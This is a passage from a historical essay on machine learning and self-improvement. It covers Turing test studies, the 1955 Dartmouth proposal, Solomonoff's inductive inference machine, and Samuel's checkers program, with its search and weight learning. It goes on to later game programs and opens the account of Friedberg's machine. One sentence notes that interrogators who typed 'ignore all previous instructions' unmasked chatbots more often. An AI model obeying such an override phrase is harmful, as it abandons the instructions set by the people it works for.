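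Longer conversations did not help interrogators much. Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 Prolific participants, who had to talk for fifteen minutes and exchanged nearly three times as many messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which interrogators chose 59 per cent of the time. LLaMa got 56 per cent, and ELIZA dropped to 17. Jones and Bergen leave open whether a test of several hours, expert interrogators or a cash prize for being right would change the result.

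There is some evidence that a better interrogator could identify the machine. Interrogators who said something bizarre or typed "ignore all previous instructions" were more accurate, though perhaps only because they were better players anyway. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), language models read pairs of dialogues and tried to pick the one between two humans. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was right about 78 per cent of the time. So the transcripts still contain signs of which witness is the machine, and a careful reader can use them to do better than Turing's 70 per cent. But his forecast was about an average interrogator, and he presumably meant a person.

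### "At least 100 years"

Turing later gave a much longer estimate. On 10 January 1952 the BBC recorded *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, a discussion between Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. Turing described a different version of the test, in which a jury judges several times and the machine must fool "a considerable proportion" of its members. Newman suggested that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance if no questions were barred. Turing agreed and said it would take at least 100 years.

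Proudfoot cites this remark against the "myth" that Turing expected a machine to pass around the year 2000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* says he thought it would not be too long before computers did well at the game. The two readings are compatible if he had different levels of success in mind, and I think he did, because fooling an average person three times in ten after five minutes is much easier than holding out against Newman for as long as Newman liked.

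Turing's 1952 estimate runs to 2052, but it already looks too cautious. Jones and Bergen barred no questions, and the machines stood a very good chance after 74 years. One can still defend Turing by arguing that the harder test has yet to take place, since their interrogators mostly made small talk and nobody as sharp or as persistent as Newman has questioned the machines for an afternoon under controlled conditions.

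### Speaking of machines thinking

*The Trouble with the Turing Test*, in The New Atlantis, takes the third part of the forecast to mean that the general public would have no qualms about saying that computers think. This was wrong, at least among the educated people Turing mentioned, because anyone who spoke of machines thinking in 2000 could still expect to be contradicted. Copeland wrote in 2004 that debate over the test "still rages". One objection still being debated dated from 1956, when Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out that a machine could pass by looking up every reply in a gigantic table, which hardly anyone would call thinking. Copeland answers that no such table could exist in the real world. Even a single message of 300 characters, made only of letters and spaces, has about 10^429 possible forms.

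The use of words has shifted since then. Researchers now use "reasoning effort" as the name of an ordinary model setting, as *Inverse Turing Bench* does, without defending the word "reasoning". Opinion has shifted less. Jones and Bergen cite a count of more than 800 separate claims and counterarguments about the test, and conclude from their own results that it measures how humanlike a machine seems rather than directly testing intelligence. In *Was the Turing test always meaningless?*, Ball doubts that it has any value as a benchmark.

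Only a poll could settle Turing's prediction about educated opinion, although he had called it absurd to answer "Can machines think?" by taking a Gallup poll.

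## What did the Dartmouth proposal of 1955 say about self-improvement?

Five years after Turing's paper, four American researchers asked for money to spend a summer studying thinking machines, and one of their aims was to make machines improve themselves. They were John McCarthy, who taught mathematics at Dartmouth College; Marvin Minsky, a junior fellow at Harvard; Nathaniel Rochester, who managed information research at IBM; and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Their request, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), is dated 31 August.

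The Dartmouth proposal asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 so that ten people could work together for two months in the summer of 1956. The plan rested on the conjecture that people could, at least in theory, describe learning and all the other parts of intelligence exactly enough for a machine to simulate them. The group had four aims. It would try to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve kinds of problems "now reserved for humans, and improve themselves". The proposal suggested that a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a single summer.

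### The fifth of seven problems

They then listed seven aspects of the subject.

| Problem | What the four wrote about it | Earlier work they mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Automatic computers | The main obstacle is writing programs that make full use of the machines | None |
| 2. Language | Much of human thought may consist of manipulating words by rules | None |
| 3. Neuron nets | How can one arrange imaginary neurons so that they form concepts? | Nine researchers by name, including Minsky and Rochester |
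| 4. Size of a calculation | One needs a way to measure how efficient a calculation is | Partial results by Shannon and McCarthy |
| 5. Self-improvement | A truly intelligent machine will probably improve itself | "Some schemes", without names |
| 6. Abstractions | It seems worthwhile to classify them and describe how machines could form them | None |
| 7. Randomness and creativity | Creative thinking may be orderly thinking plus some controlled randomness | None |

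In the Dartmouth proposal, McCarthy, Minsky, Rochester and Shannon listed self-improvement as their fifth problem and gave it about 40 words, fewer than any other problem except abstractions. They wrote that a truly intelligent machine would probably carry out activities "which may best be described as self-improvement". They added that some schemes for this had been proposed and were worth further study, and thought it likely that the question could also be studied abstractly. They gave no definition or example, and did not say whether the machine would improve its stored values, its program or its successor.

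Turing wanted a simple machine to become intelligent by learning, whereas McCarthy and colleagues described a machine that was already intelligent and would improve itself as a result. They wrote nothing about how far or how fast the improvement might go.

The four probably used "self-improvement" to mean something more ambitious than learning, even if they had no clear idea what it was. Minsky wrote in the same document that it was not difficult to design a machine that learns by trial and error, and he had already built a learning machine. The four would hardly have said that a truly intelligent machine would "probably" do something that a simple one could already do. Still, "self-improvement" may have been their heading for learning, since they named learning in the conjecture but did not list it as a separate problem.

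The remark about abstract study may refer to the fourth problem, which called for a measure of efficiency. A machine that replaced one of its programs with another that gave the same answers in fewer steps would clearly have improved itself, and a general theory of such replacements would need such a measure. The proposal does not make this connection.

### Which schemes did they have in mind?

The proposal does not name the schemes, so any list of them is conjecture. The most likely candidates are machines its authors had built or knew well. According to McCarthy's *The Dartmouth Workshop*, Minsky and Dean Edmunds had built a simple learning machine based on a neural net in 1950, and Shannon had built a mechanical mouse that searched a maze for a goal. McCarthy spent the summer of 1955 at IBM, where Arthur Samuel's checkers program was already running.

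The homeostat, a machine by the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, is another good candidate. Shannon and McCarthy had suggested Ashby as a participant when they met the Rockefeller Foundation in June 1955, according to Grace Solomonoff in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*. The homeostat had four units, each with a magnetic needle that stayed near the centre while the machine was stable. If a needle swung over and hit a stop, the machine changed some of its own connections, and it kept changing them until it was stable again.

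Turing's child machine would also fit the description, but the Dartmouth proposal did not cite his 1950 paper. The homeostat comes closest to self-modification because it rewired itself. The others learned from experience or searched, and none of them designed a successor.

### What the four planned to work on

Each author also wrote a statement of his own research plans. None of them used the word "self-improvement", but all four plans are somewhat related to the idea.

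Minsky started from trial and error. A machine told by a teacher only whether it has succeeded or failed can learn to respond correctly, but in a complicated environment it will make progress only by "painfully slow steps". Minsky wanted the machine to form abstractions from both what it sensed and what it did, and to pair the two so that it could predict what it would sense after a given action. It would gradually build an abstract model of its environment, and look for solutions to a problem within the model before trying them in the world. He thought people would have to call such behaviour rather "imaginative".

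A machine could save a lot of time by predicting the results of its actions before taking them. Suppose it can take any of four actions at each step and needs the right sequence of six to reach its goal. Trying all 4,096 sequences at one second per action would take almost seven hours. With a good model that could predict the result of one action in 100 instructions, an IBM 704 could check every sequence in about a minute. The machine would then have to carry out only the one that worked.

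This is learning from experience, and the machine models only its surroundings. If it also had a model of its own program, it could test a change to itself before making it, as Turing had foreseen. Minsky did not suggest this in 1955, though he later wrote about self-improving programs. He called his 1955 proposal "very tentative" and hoped to have it nearly ready for programming by the following summer.

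Rochester wrote about originality. He borrowed an idea from the British psychologist Kenneth Craik, who thought the mind builds little engines that simulate its environment. If no one has solved a problem, Rochester argued, the stored rules for solving it must be slightly wrong, and the thinker has to try modifications of the engine until one works. For a stored-program computer, that would mean correcting its own rules, so Rochester came closer than the others to describing self-modification.

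He saw that the difficulty was choosing the modifications. There are far too many to try, and he expected purely random ones to fail. If a program generated a random number once in every 10,000 steps and executed it as an instruction, "the result would probably be chaos". At the 704's speed, this would happen about four times a second, and before long the machine would probably try something forbidden or stop.

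According to Rochester, people make more useful mistakes than computers do. An error in a computer's memory is as likely to be in the first digit of a number as in the last, but someone who is half asleep or slightly drunk tends to say things that almost make sense. He speculated that a slight error of reasoning in the brain might introduce randomness "in just the right way". He had not learned how to copy this from simulating neuron nets. He planned next to write a program for some limited class of problems that require originality, and said he did not know how many "years or generations" success would take.

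McCarthy wanted to construct an artificial language with some of the advantages of English, such as letting a speaker refer to himself and comment on his progress with a problem. A program with such a language could record that its present method was making no progress, which it would need to know before it could sensibly choose a better one. Shannon proposed to develop a series of theoretical environments, from simple to complex, each with a matching brain model that could adapt to it by itself. But Shannon would design each new model, much as Turing's experimenter would choose the next child machine.

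### The summer of 1956

The Rockefeller Foundation granted $7,500, a little over half of what the four had requested. McCarthy wrote to the foundation in May 1956 that the group would concentrate on programming a computer to form concepts and generalizations, which is closer to the proposal's sixth problem, abstractions, than to its fifth, self-improvement.

The meeting ran from about 18 June to 17 August. Grace Solomonoff's account draws on notes by her husband Ray and by Trenchard More, whom Rochester sent in his place for three weeks. Only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed for the whole summer, and between three and eight people came to the daily sessions. On 7 August McCarthy suggested chess as a common project. Minsky strongly opposed it and wanted geometry, while Rochester was willing to go along if nobody had a better idea. The group never agreed on a project.

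Several people talked about machines that learn. Ashby described the homeostat on 23 July, and the notes record two serious weaknesses. First, it kept no memory of its solutions. If it learned to handle situation A and then situation B, it took as long to relearn A as it had the first time. Second, the time it needed grew exponentially with the number of units. If each unit had an even chance of settling after a change of connections, and all of them had to settle together, four units would need 16 attempts on average and twenty would need about a million.

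Alex Bernstein of IBM, who was writing a chess program, suggested adjusting a program's weights so that it would have chosen the winning player's moves. Minsky talked about proving geometry theorems using diagrams. Solomonoff thought that Minsky's main idea was to study heuristics, or rules of thumb, and eventually to generalize about them to get methods of inventing new ones. A machine that could do that last step itself would be improving its own way of solving problems.

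### Solomonoff's inductive inference machine

Only one surviving paper from the summer clearly addresses the fifth problem. In *An Inductive Inference Machine*, dated 14 August 1956, Ray Solomonoff described a machine that would learn arithmetic from correctly worked examples. Each example is a grid of symbols. After an equals sign, for instance, the lower row copies the upper one, so 1001 has 1001 beneath it. After a tilde, the lower row swaps 0s and 1s, so 0101 has 1010 beneath it. The machine then gets an example with a digit missing and has to fill it in.

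The machine looks for small patterns that have always held so far, starting with the simplest. If it has seen only equals signs, "a 1 stands below every 1" works well. The first tilde example contradicts this pattern, so the machine drops it and tries larger ones, such as "a 0 right after a tilde has a 1 below it". When a pattern succeeds, the machine raises the scores of the pattern's parts and of their arrangement. It builds its next patterns from high-scoring parts and arrangements.

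So the machine has a way to assign credit, and it learns something about how to invent good patterns as well as which patterns are good. But the rules for scoring and combining stay as Solomonoff wrote them. He planned a more powerful version in which, in many cases, the rules for making new abstractions would themselves be abstractions. The machine could then test and replace its own rules by the method it used for everything else, so he considered it "particularly adapted to work on the problem of improving itself". Similarly, the noughts-and-crosses program that swaps its rules could improve its swapping routine if that routine were in the same list as the rules.

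The simple version of Solomonoff's machine could not have judged new methods of inventing patterns, because it rejected a pattern after a single counterexample, and even a better method will sometimes fail. Solomonoff recognized that judging a method is a question of probability, and he proposed a version that would make probabilistic predictions. He did not work out how many trials this would take. If it took 100 problems to judge a new method, and one new method in 1,000 was an improvement, the machine would need 100,000 problems on average to find each improvement.

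He also wanted the machine to be general. He noted that if McCarthy's machine worked with only one system of logic, any rules it found for improving programs would probably be useless for, say, trigonometry. The same objection applies to any program that improves itself at a single task.

In 1956 all this existed only on paper. Solomonoff worked through twenty sample problems, and the simple machine could learn only the most elementary arithmetic. When he presented the idea on 10 July, Shannon suggested simulating the machine by hand, and McCarthy worried about the length of some of the searches.

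### An aim or an item on a list?

The four organisers listed self-improvement among their aims in the proposal, but none of them planned to work on it directly. McCarthy did not return to it in his recollections of 1987 and 2006, though he warned that he remembered well only the events that touched his own interests. The *Directory of Box A*, a list of papers from Solomonoff's files, also suggests that self-improvement received little attention. It includes titles on logic, geometry, cell assemblies and the speed of Turing machines, but none on self-improvement.

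The plan was partly to blame, because McCarthy had hoped that a group of clever people could make substantial progress in one summer, which he called "very much over optimistic" in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007). He thought the result was disappointing mainly because the participants all had their own research agendas and stuck to them. This affected other problems on the list too, but people were already working on neuron nets and abstractions, while only Solomonoff arrived with an agenda that led to self-improvement.

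Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, recalls the Dartmouth item and Turing's child machine, and then describes half a century of consistent failure to build a system that learns and improves itself indefinitely. The Dartmouth group never tried to build such a system. By McCarthy's account, only Samuel and a team led by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came to Dartmouth with results from working programs. Newell and Simon's team had a program that proved theorems in logic. Samuel, according to Solomonoff's notes, was "entirely interested in the learning problem, not so much in checkers".

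## How did Samuel's checkers program learn, and how far did it get?

Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program for the IBM 701 computer in 1952, rewrote it for the IBM 704 in 1954, and in 1955 had a version that learned. The program was first shown publicly on television on 24 February 1956. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, which reprints part of a 1997 book by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, IBM's president arranged a demonstration for shareholders and correctly predicted that it would raise the company's stock price by fifteen points.

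Samuel wanted to study learning, and checkers was convenient for this. The rules are simple and many people can judge the play, but no computer of the time could calculate a game to the end. Samuel estimated that there were about 10^40 move choices, which would take 10^21 centuries to explore at three choices every billionth of a second. He consistently avoided making the program stronger by giving it standard openings or other expert knowledge.

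Samuel had considered training a randomly connected network by reward and punishment, as Turing had imagined for his unorganised machines. Such a network might in principle learn anything, but the ones people could build were tiny compared with an animal's nervous system. He instead wrote a highly organised program that could learn only certain things about one game, and accepted that it would need reprogramming for each new application.

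### How the program chose a move

The program worked out every move it could make, then every reply to each, and so on. Samuel measured this look-ahead in plies, where one ply is a move by one player. The program normally looked at least three plies ahead and kept going if a capture was pending, because scoring a position halfway through an exchange of pieces is misleading.

At the end of each line of moves, the program scored the position with a weighted sum that Samuel called the scoring polynomial. In the version with 16 adjustable terms, it looked like this:

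score = piece advantage + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆

Each x compares the two sides on some property of the position, such as how many squares they can move to or how many kings they have in the centre. Each w is a positive or negative weight that determines how much the property counts. Scoring one position took 7.5 milliseconds, so the program could score at most 4,000 positions in its usual 30 seconds.

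Samuel set the scoring of piece advantage himself, and learning never altered it. He valued two kings the same as three ordinary pieces, and designed the calculation so that the program would trade pieces when it was ahead and avoid trades when it was behind. If he had reversed the sign of this score, the program would have learned to play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose.

The program chose moves by assuming that the opponent would make the reply that was worst for the program. Suppose the program can make move A or move B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The positions after A score +8 and −3, and the positions after B score +2 and +1. The opponent would answer A with the reply that leads to −3, so A is worth −3. B is worth +1 by the same reasoning, so the program plays B. This procedure, called minimax, also gives the current position a score of +1. Samuel called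 this a backed-up score because the program carries it back from the end of the look-ahead, and both of his learning methods depend on it.

### Learning by rote

In rote learning, the program stored positions from its games along with their backed-up scores. When a stored position came up again, the program could look up its score and use the time saved to search further.

A stored score can also extend the search. Suppose the program always looks three plies ahead, and one of the positions it reaches at the third ply is already in its memory. The stored score came from a search three plies deep, so the program is effectively looking six plies ahead along that line. It then stores the new score for the position it started from. If that position later appears at the end of another search, the program will effectively be looking nine plies ahead.

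Some early attempts failed because the program could not steer toward a win. Two kings almost always beat one king, so once the program had stored enough of these endings, every move it considered led to a position with a winning score, and the scores did not show which moves brought the win closer. Samuel fixed this by shrinking each score slightly for every ply (one player's move) it was carried back. The program then chose quick wins over slow ones and slow losses over quick ones.

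Samuel also had to stop the memory filling up with useless positions. Each stored position had an age, which went up about once every 20 moves and halved whenever the program used the position. The program deleted any position whose age reached a set limit. Samuel based this forgetting on "the frailty of human memories".

After playing against itself and many people, including several masters, and being given many games copied from books, the program had about 53,000 positions on magnetic tape. It played a very good opening and recognised most won and lost endings many moves in advance, but its middle game had not improved much. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice and definitely not an expert. He estimated that it would need at least twenty times as many positions to improve its middle game significantly. At 3.8 machine words each, these would fill about four million words, four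 times what he thought the 704 could search effectively.

Remembering positions is much more useful in openings and endings than in middle games. Openings repeat and endings have few pieces, while middle games have so many possible positions that the same one seldom occurs twice.

### Learning the weights

Samuel's other method, learning by generalisation, uses each position to correct the weights in the polynomial without storing the position afterwards, so its memory use stays the same however long the program plays.

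Samuel split the program into two players. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, and Beta kept the same polynomial for a whole game. If Alpha won, or was ahead when the game stopped, Beta took over Alpha's polynomial. If Beta won, Alpha got a black mark. Samuel assumed that three black marks meant Alpha was on the wrong track, so the program then set Alpha's largest weight to zero.

Because Alpha improved by small steps, it could get stuck with weights that no small change would improve, even if much better ones existed. Knocking out the leading term moved Alpha away from such a point, so that it might find better weights elsewhere. Samuel could also step in by hand and restore earlier weights if the learning went badly wrong.

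Alpha corrected its weights after each move, but its only measure of a position was the polynomial it was trying to improve. Samuel therefore had it compare two estimates. Alpha scored a position directly and saved the result. On its next turn, it looked ahead and calculated a backed-up score for the new position. The backed-up score is usually better because it takes into account what has happened since and several more moves that are likely to follow. Delta is the backed-up score minus the saved one. If delta is positive, the saved score was too low, so the terms that had raised it deserved more weight. If delta is negative, the terms that had lowered the score deserved more weight.

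With this method, a program's saved and backed-up scores would agree perfectly if it scored every position by counting the squares on the board, which never change, even though it would know nothing about checkers. The piece advantage term, whose weight is fixed, prevents this. Its value changes as pieces are captured, and the other terms can reduce delta only by helping to predict those changes.

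### One correction in numbers

For each term, the program kept a correlation coefficient C, which measured how often the term and delta had the same sign. C was +1 for a term that always agreed with delta, −1 for one that always disagreed, and 0 for one that agreed half the time. If C became negative, the program reversed the sign of the term's weight.

Each update moved C 1/N of the way towards +1 for agreement or −1 for disagreement. N was 16 until the program had used the term 32 times, then 32 until it had used it 64 times, and so on up to 256. C therefore changed quickly for new terms and slowly for old ones, but it never became fixed. A change in the piece advantage doubled the correction, and an almost certain win or loss quadrupled it.

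The program then turned the Cs into weights, all of them powers of two. Samuel described a rule based on the ratio between two Cs, but the weights he published fit a different rule, in which the term with the largest C gets the weight 2^18. For every other term, the exponent is 18 times its C divided by the largest C, rounded to a whole number.

After 42 games, the largest C was 0.45. The term for "the move", a positional advantage also called the opposition, had a C of 0.19. The exponent is 18 × 0.19 / 0.45 = 7.6, which rounds to 8, so the weight was 2^8, or 256. The program had adjusted this term 91 times, so N was 64.

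Suppose Alpha has "the move", which raises its saved score, but delta turns out negative. The term's sign is opposite to delta's, so C falls to 0.19 − 1.19/64, or about 0.171. The exponent is now 18 × 0.171 / 0.45 = 6.9, which rounds to 7, so this one wrong prediction halves the weight from 256 to 128. If the opponent had held "the move" instead, the term's sign would have matched delta's, and C would have risen to 0.19 + 0.81/64, or about 0.203. The exponent would have been 8.1, and the weight would have stayed at 256.

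(This assumes that the leading term was zero in that position, so that its own C did not change.)

Weighting terms by powers of two greatly exaggerated small differences between them. Ignoring the doubled and quadrupled corrections, a C of 0.45 means a term was right about 72 per cent of the time and a C of 0.19 means about 60 per cent, yet the better term counted 1,024 times as much. Samuel chose powers of two to widen the range of weights, and as a result a few terms determined most of the scores.

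The program used only 16 of Samuel's 38 terms at a time. After each move, it put a tally mark against the term with the lowest C. When a term had eight marks, the program moved it to the bottom of the reserve list and replaced it with the term at the top. With 22 terms in reserve, a discarded term would return to use after about 176 moves.

### Two series of 28 games

Samuel's first test began with a polynomial of 16 arbitrarily chosen terms, all with equal weights. Alpha and Beta played 28 games, averaging 68 moves, and about 20 moves per game changed the polynomial. Alpha won 16 and lost 12.

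| Games | Alpha won | Alpha lost | Changes in the leading term | Quality of play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3 | 4 | At least 14 | Extremely poor |
| 8–14 | 6 | 1 | At least 8 | Improving steadily, but still rather bad |
| 15–21 | 5 | 2 | 8 | "Tricky but beatable", according to fairly good amateurs |
| 22–28 | 2 | 5 | At least 4 | "A better-than-average player" |

Alpha had its worst results at the end, when the play was at its best, because Beta inherited the polynomial whenever Alpha won and so became a stronger opponent. The number of wins is therefore a poor measure of how much the program had learned. Samuel's evidence for improvement is mostly the opinion of people who saw the program play, which is weaker evidence than, for example, a match between the final polynomial and the original one.

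The learning was fast but erratic. At least 20 different terms held the top position at some time, and two of them returned to it later with their signs reversed. Samuel had already fixed one cause of instability by recalculating the saved score after every change in the weights. Before that, the program had compared scores calculated with different weights, and the weights swung back and forth like the current in an electrical circuit with a long feedback delay. He now identified four more faults.

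| Fault | Repair |
|---|---|
| Bad moves by the opponent raised Alpha's score and misled the learning | When delta was positive, correct only the terms that had opposed the overall verdict |
| New terms arrived too often and reached the top on too little evidence | Replace a term every 32 moves instead of every 8 |
| Credit went to the position just before a spectacular gain, not to the earlier moves that prepared it | Compare scores across more moves, until the difference is large enough to count |
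| One lucky win was enough for Beta to copy Alpha | Copy Alpha only after it wins a majority of games |

The third fault is the credit assignment problem again, and Samuel admitted that he had no precise solution. His fix risked the opposite error of giving credit to a position too early in the game.

In the second series Alpha won 18 games, lost 4 and drew 6. Samuel started with terms that had done well in the first series, but ignored their old weights. After 13 or 14 games, the program detected that many terms had the wrong sign. After 31 or 32 the weights began to settle, and by game 42 it had made 1,039 sets of adjustments. The learning was clearly more stable than in the first series, but the two scores are not strictly comparable because Beta copied Alpha less often in the second, partly by design and partly because a programming error disabled the copying for some games. Samuel warned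 that the program had not played enough games to show that the method was completely stable or would necessarily find the best weights.

The two methods produced almost opposite styles of play. Rote learning soon imitated master play in the opening and avoided most of the obvious traps in the endgame, but its middle game was always poor. Generalisation never learned to open conventionally, but it soon played a good middle game and usually finished off an opponent quickly once it was a piece ahead. After 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one king in a double corner, an ending that rote learning needed its sense of direction to handle. Samuel concluded that rote learning helps most when results are long delayed or a situation needs very specialised technique, while generalisation helps most when there are many possible situations and results come quickly. He suggested combining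 the two methods but did not report any games with both.

### Better than its author?

Samuel claimed in the abstract of his 1959 paper that a computer could learn, in 8 to 10 hours of machine time, to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. He wrote that the program had to be told only the rules, which way led towards a win, and a "redundant and incomplete" list of properties that might matter, without their correct signs or weights.

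The claim is plausible, but the standard was not very high, since Samuel described the programmer as "not a very good checker player" in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967). He had also given the program more than the abstract suggests, including the value of a king, the policy on trades, and the rules for how far to search. Only 650 of the program's roughly 6,800 instructions did the generalising.

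Even so, the program learned its weights from play. Samuel did not know the right ones, and if the program had only followed his opinions about checkers, many of the weights would have had the wrong sign. His claim later became part of a dispute with Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, over whether a machine can do more than its programmer put into it.

This is learning from experience by the test of what the programmer fixed and what he left open. Samuel fixed the search, the piece advantage, the 38 terms, and the procedure for changing weights. He left open which 16 terms to use and how much each should count. When Beta took over Alpha's polynomial, its numbers improved but its program stayed the same.

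### Terms the program could not invent

Samuel knew that someone might object to his giving the program a list of terms. He agreed that the program ought to generate the terms itself, but wrote that "no satisfactory scheme for doing this has yet been devised".

Samuel himself found the problem hard. He tried several abstract ways of scoring a position without the usual checkers concepts, and none worked. He also could not define some of the concepts that experts seemed to use. He discovered a few scoring terms more or less by accident, such as one that measures how far the pieces are spread from a diagonal of the board.

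Samuel came closest to this by combining existing terms. A combined term has the value 1 if, for example, a side is ahead in mobility and controls the centre, and 0 otherwise. Every pair of terms can form four such combinations, so his 27 simple terms gave 1,404. That was too many to try at once, so Samuel chose a few himself. After 42 games, six of the twelve terms with the largest weights were combinations, including four of the top five. This suggests that the simple terms were missing something important, and that a program able to search through combinations for itself might have improved a lot.

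### The game against Nealey

In 1961 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman were putting together *Computers and Thought*, the first collection of research on artificial intelligence, and asked Samuel for a paper with an appendix on the program's best game. Samuel arranged a game against Robert Nealey, a blind checkers player from Stamford, Connecticut, and the program won it in 1962.

IBM's *Research News* described Nealey as a former state champion and one of the nation's foremost players. According to the University of Alberta extract, he did not win the Connecticut title until 1966, and no recognised master had ever won it. Schaeffer and Lake (1996), in *Solving the Game of Checkers*, write that he never rose higher than one class below master.

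Schaeffer later analysed the game with Chinook, the much stronger checkers program that his group developed at Alberta. The position was drawn until Nealey's sixteenth move, when he gave up the last piece guarding his back row and so let the program get a king. Chinook needed to search only eleven plies to prove that this move lost. Nine moves later Samuel's program weakened its own back row, a blunder that should have let Nealey draw. Nealey missed the chance, and after the game he praised the machine for playing "a perfect ending without one misstep".

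Nealey and the program played a six-game rematch by post that lasted more than five months. Nealey won one game and drew five. IBM then sponsored the world championship match between Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury on condition that both men also play Samuel's program. Schaeffer and Lake report that the program lost all eight games, four against each man, and date this to 1965, although Schaeffer's book gives 1966. Samuel also reported that in 1965 the program drew one hurried game with Hellman across the board, after losing all four of their games by post. K. D. Hanson, the Pacific Coast champion, beat later versions twice.

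A single win against a good local player gave Samuel's program an exaggerated reputation. In 1965 the mathematician Richard Bellman predicted that checkers would be a "completely decidable game" within ten years, and by the late 1970s magazines were describing computers as unbeatable at it. Most researchers who might have worked on checkers moved to chess. In 1992 Schaeffer asked a member of Canada's main science funding agency why it had rejected his application. The man replied, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?" Samuel never believed he had. According to Schaeffer and Lake, he apologised in a letter for the trouble the misconception had caused and admitted he had no idea how to make his program good enough to compete with the world champion.

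### What Samuel changed by 1967

In his 1967 paper, Samuel improved both the search and the scoring. The search relies heavily on alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot affect the result. In the earlier example, suppose the program examines move B first and finds that it is worth +1. If it then finds that one reply to move A leads to −3, it can drop A without examining the other reply, which leads to +8, because the opponent would choose the −3 reply. Samuel calculated that with eight moves to choose from at every turn and the best moves examined first, the program could look ten plies ahead in about five minutes, compared with more than 1,000 hours without pruning.

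He also found a replacement for the polynomial, which he called signature tables. A weighted sum treats each property separately, so it cannot represent that a strong back row may matter much more when the opponent is about to get a king. Following a suggestion by Arnold Griffith, a graduate student at MIT, Samuel put the properties into small groups and made a table for each group, with one entry for every combination of values. A group of five properties with three possible values each needs a table of 243 entries. In later versions, the results from one set of tables became the inputs to another.

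The program now learned mainly from games between masters instead of by playing itself. Samuel gave it about 250,000 positions from these games, and it adjusted its scoring to favour the moves that the masters had chosen. It could study 300 to 600 moves a minute, compared with about one a minute in actual play. Samuel measured progress by comparing how many of the alternative moves the program rated below the master's move with how many it rated as high or higher. A score of 1 meant that the master's move always ranked first, and 0 meant that it beat only half of the alternatives. After about 174,000 moves, the signature tables reached 0.48, which means they ranked the master's move above 74 per cent of the alternatives. The polynomial levelled off at 0.26, or 63 per cent, after only 50,000 moves. These figures are for scoring almost without look-ahead. With look-ahead, the finished program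 followed the masters much more often.

The master games also revealed a mistake in the earlier learning. One of the 1959 terms gave credit for guarding the back row. In the second series the program discarded this term without ever adjusting it, probably because the term was usually zero. Its C would then have stayed at zero, and it would have collected tally marks until it dropped out. But when Samuel calculated coefficients from about 150,000 master moves, the same term had the largest weight in the opening and in one of the later phases. The tally system was biased against terms that seldom apply but matter a lot when they do. Nealey lost in 1962 because he neglected the back row.

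More terms were not always better, however. Samuel replayed the program's six poorest moves from the rematch with Nealey. Increasing the number of terms from 15 to 20 improved none of them, but reducing it to 10 clearly improved two. He suspected that many unimportant terms could sometimes together outweigh an important one.

Samuel made no progress on getting the program to invent its own terms. It still used his list in 1967, when he wrote that this goal remained "as far in the future as it seemed to be in 1959". He had consulted some of the best players in the world, but they mostly could not put their knowledge into words, let alone words a programmer could use.

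### Programs that find their own terms

Later checkers programs became much stronger without solving this problem. A Duke University team's program beat Elbert Lowder, a grandmaster, in a single game in 1977, but lost the match by two wins to one, with two draws. Chinook, which Schaeffer's group started in 1989, took the world title in 1994 when the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew for health reasons after six draws. The group chose the 25 components of Chinook's polynomial and their weights after long discussions with a checkers expert. Most of the program's strength came from searching about nineteen plies deep and from a database with the correct result for every position of eight pieces or fewer. The University of Alberta's *Project Milestones* dates the real solution of checkers, which is a draw with perfect play by both sides, to 2007, 45 years after the Nealey game.

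Programs that invented their own useful terms came from other games, and from the neural networks that Samuel had passed over. Gerald Tesauro wrote TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, at IBM in the early 1990s. Instead of a list of terms, it used a network of simple units that formed its own combinations of what was on the board. It played against itself and corrected each estimate using a later one, as Alpha had done. The first version had no built-in knowledge of backgammon strategy but played about as well as the best earlier programs. It came close to the best human players only after Tesauro added some hand-made features.

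DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, used no hand-made features. It learned chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go from their rules, and beat the strongest existing program in each. Like Samuel's program, it used look-ahead to correct the judgement that guided the look-ahead. It learned chess in about nine hours, close to the 8 to 10 hours in Samuel's abstract, but it played about 44 million games against itself on thousands of specialised processors, while Samuel's published weights came from 42 games. Samuel was therefore right that a program could find its own terms, but the method needed about a million times as much practice as he could give it.

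AlphaZero still learned from experience. Training changed the numbers stored in its network, which encoded its features, but didn't change the network's structure, the search or the rule for adjusting the numbers, all of which DeepMind's programmers had written.

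## Why did Friedberg's program-writing machine learn so little?

Samuel let his checkers program adjust a few dozen numbers and wrote everything else himself, whereas Richard Friedberg left an entire program open to change. Friedberg, a Harvard medical student, spent the summer of 1957 at IBM's research centre in Poughkeepsie, New York, where he used an IBM 704 to simulate a small computer. The simulated computer began with random instructions and had to arrive at a working program by trial and error.

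Friedberg's reason for trying to make a machine learn was much like Turing's and Samuel's. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'*, he thought there were only two ways to get a machine to translate languages, practise a profession or direct an organization. People could either reduce these activities to a science so exact that they could tell the machine precisely what to do, or develop a machine that could manage without precise instructions. He tried the second.

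### Herman, Teacher and Learner

Friedberg called the simulated computer Herman. Its program had 64 instructions, each in a numbered location. In one of the simplest tasks, Herman had to find the AND of two binary digits (1 if both are 1, otherwise 0) and put the answer in an assigned place in its memory. Another part of the system, the Teacher, checked the answer and reported only success or failure. A third part, the Learner, chose Herman's instructions.

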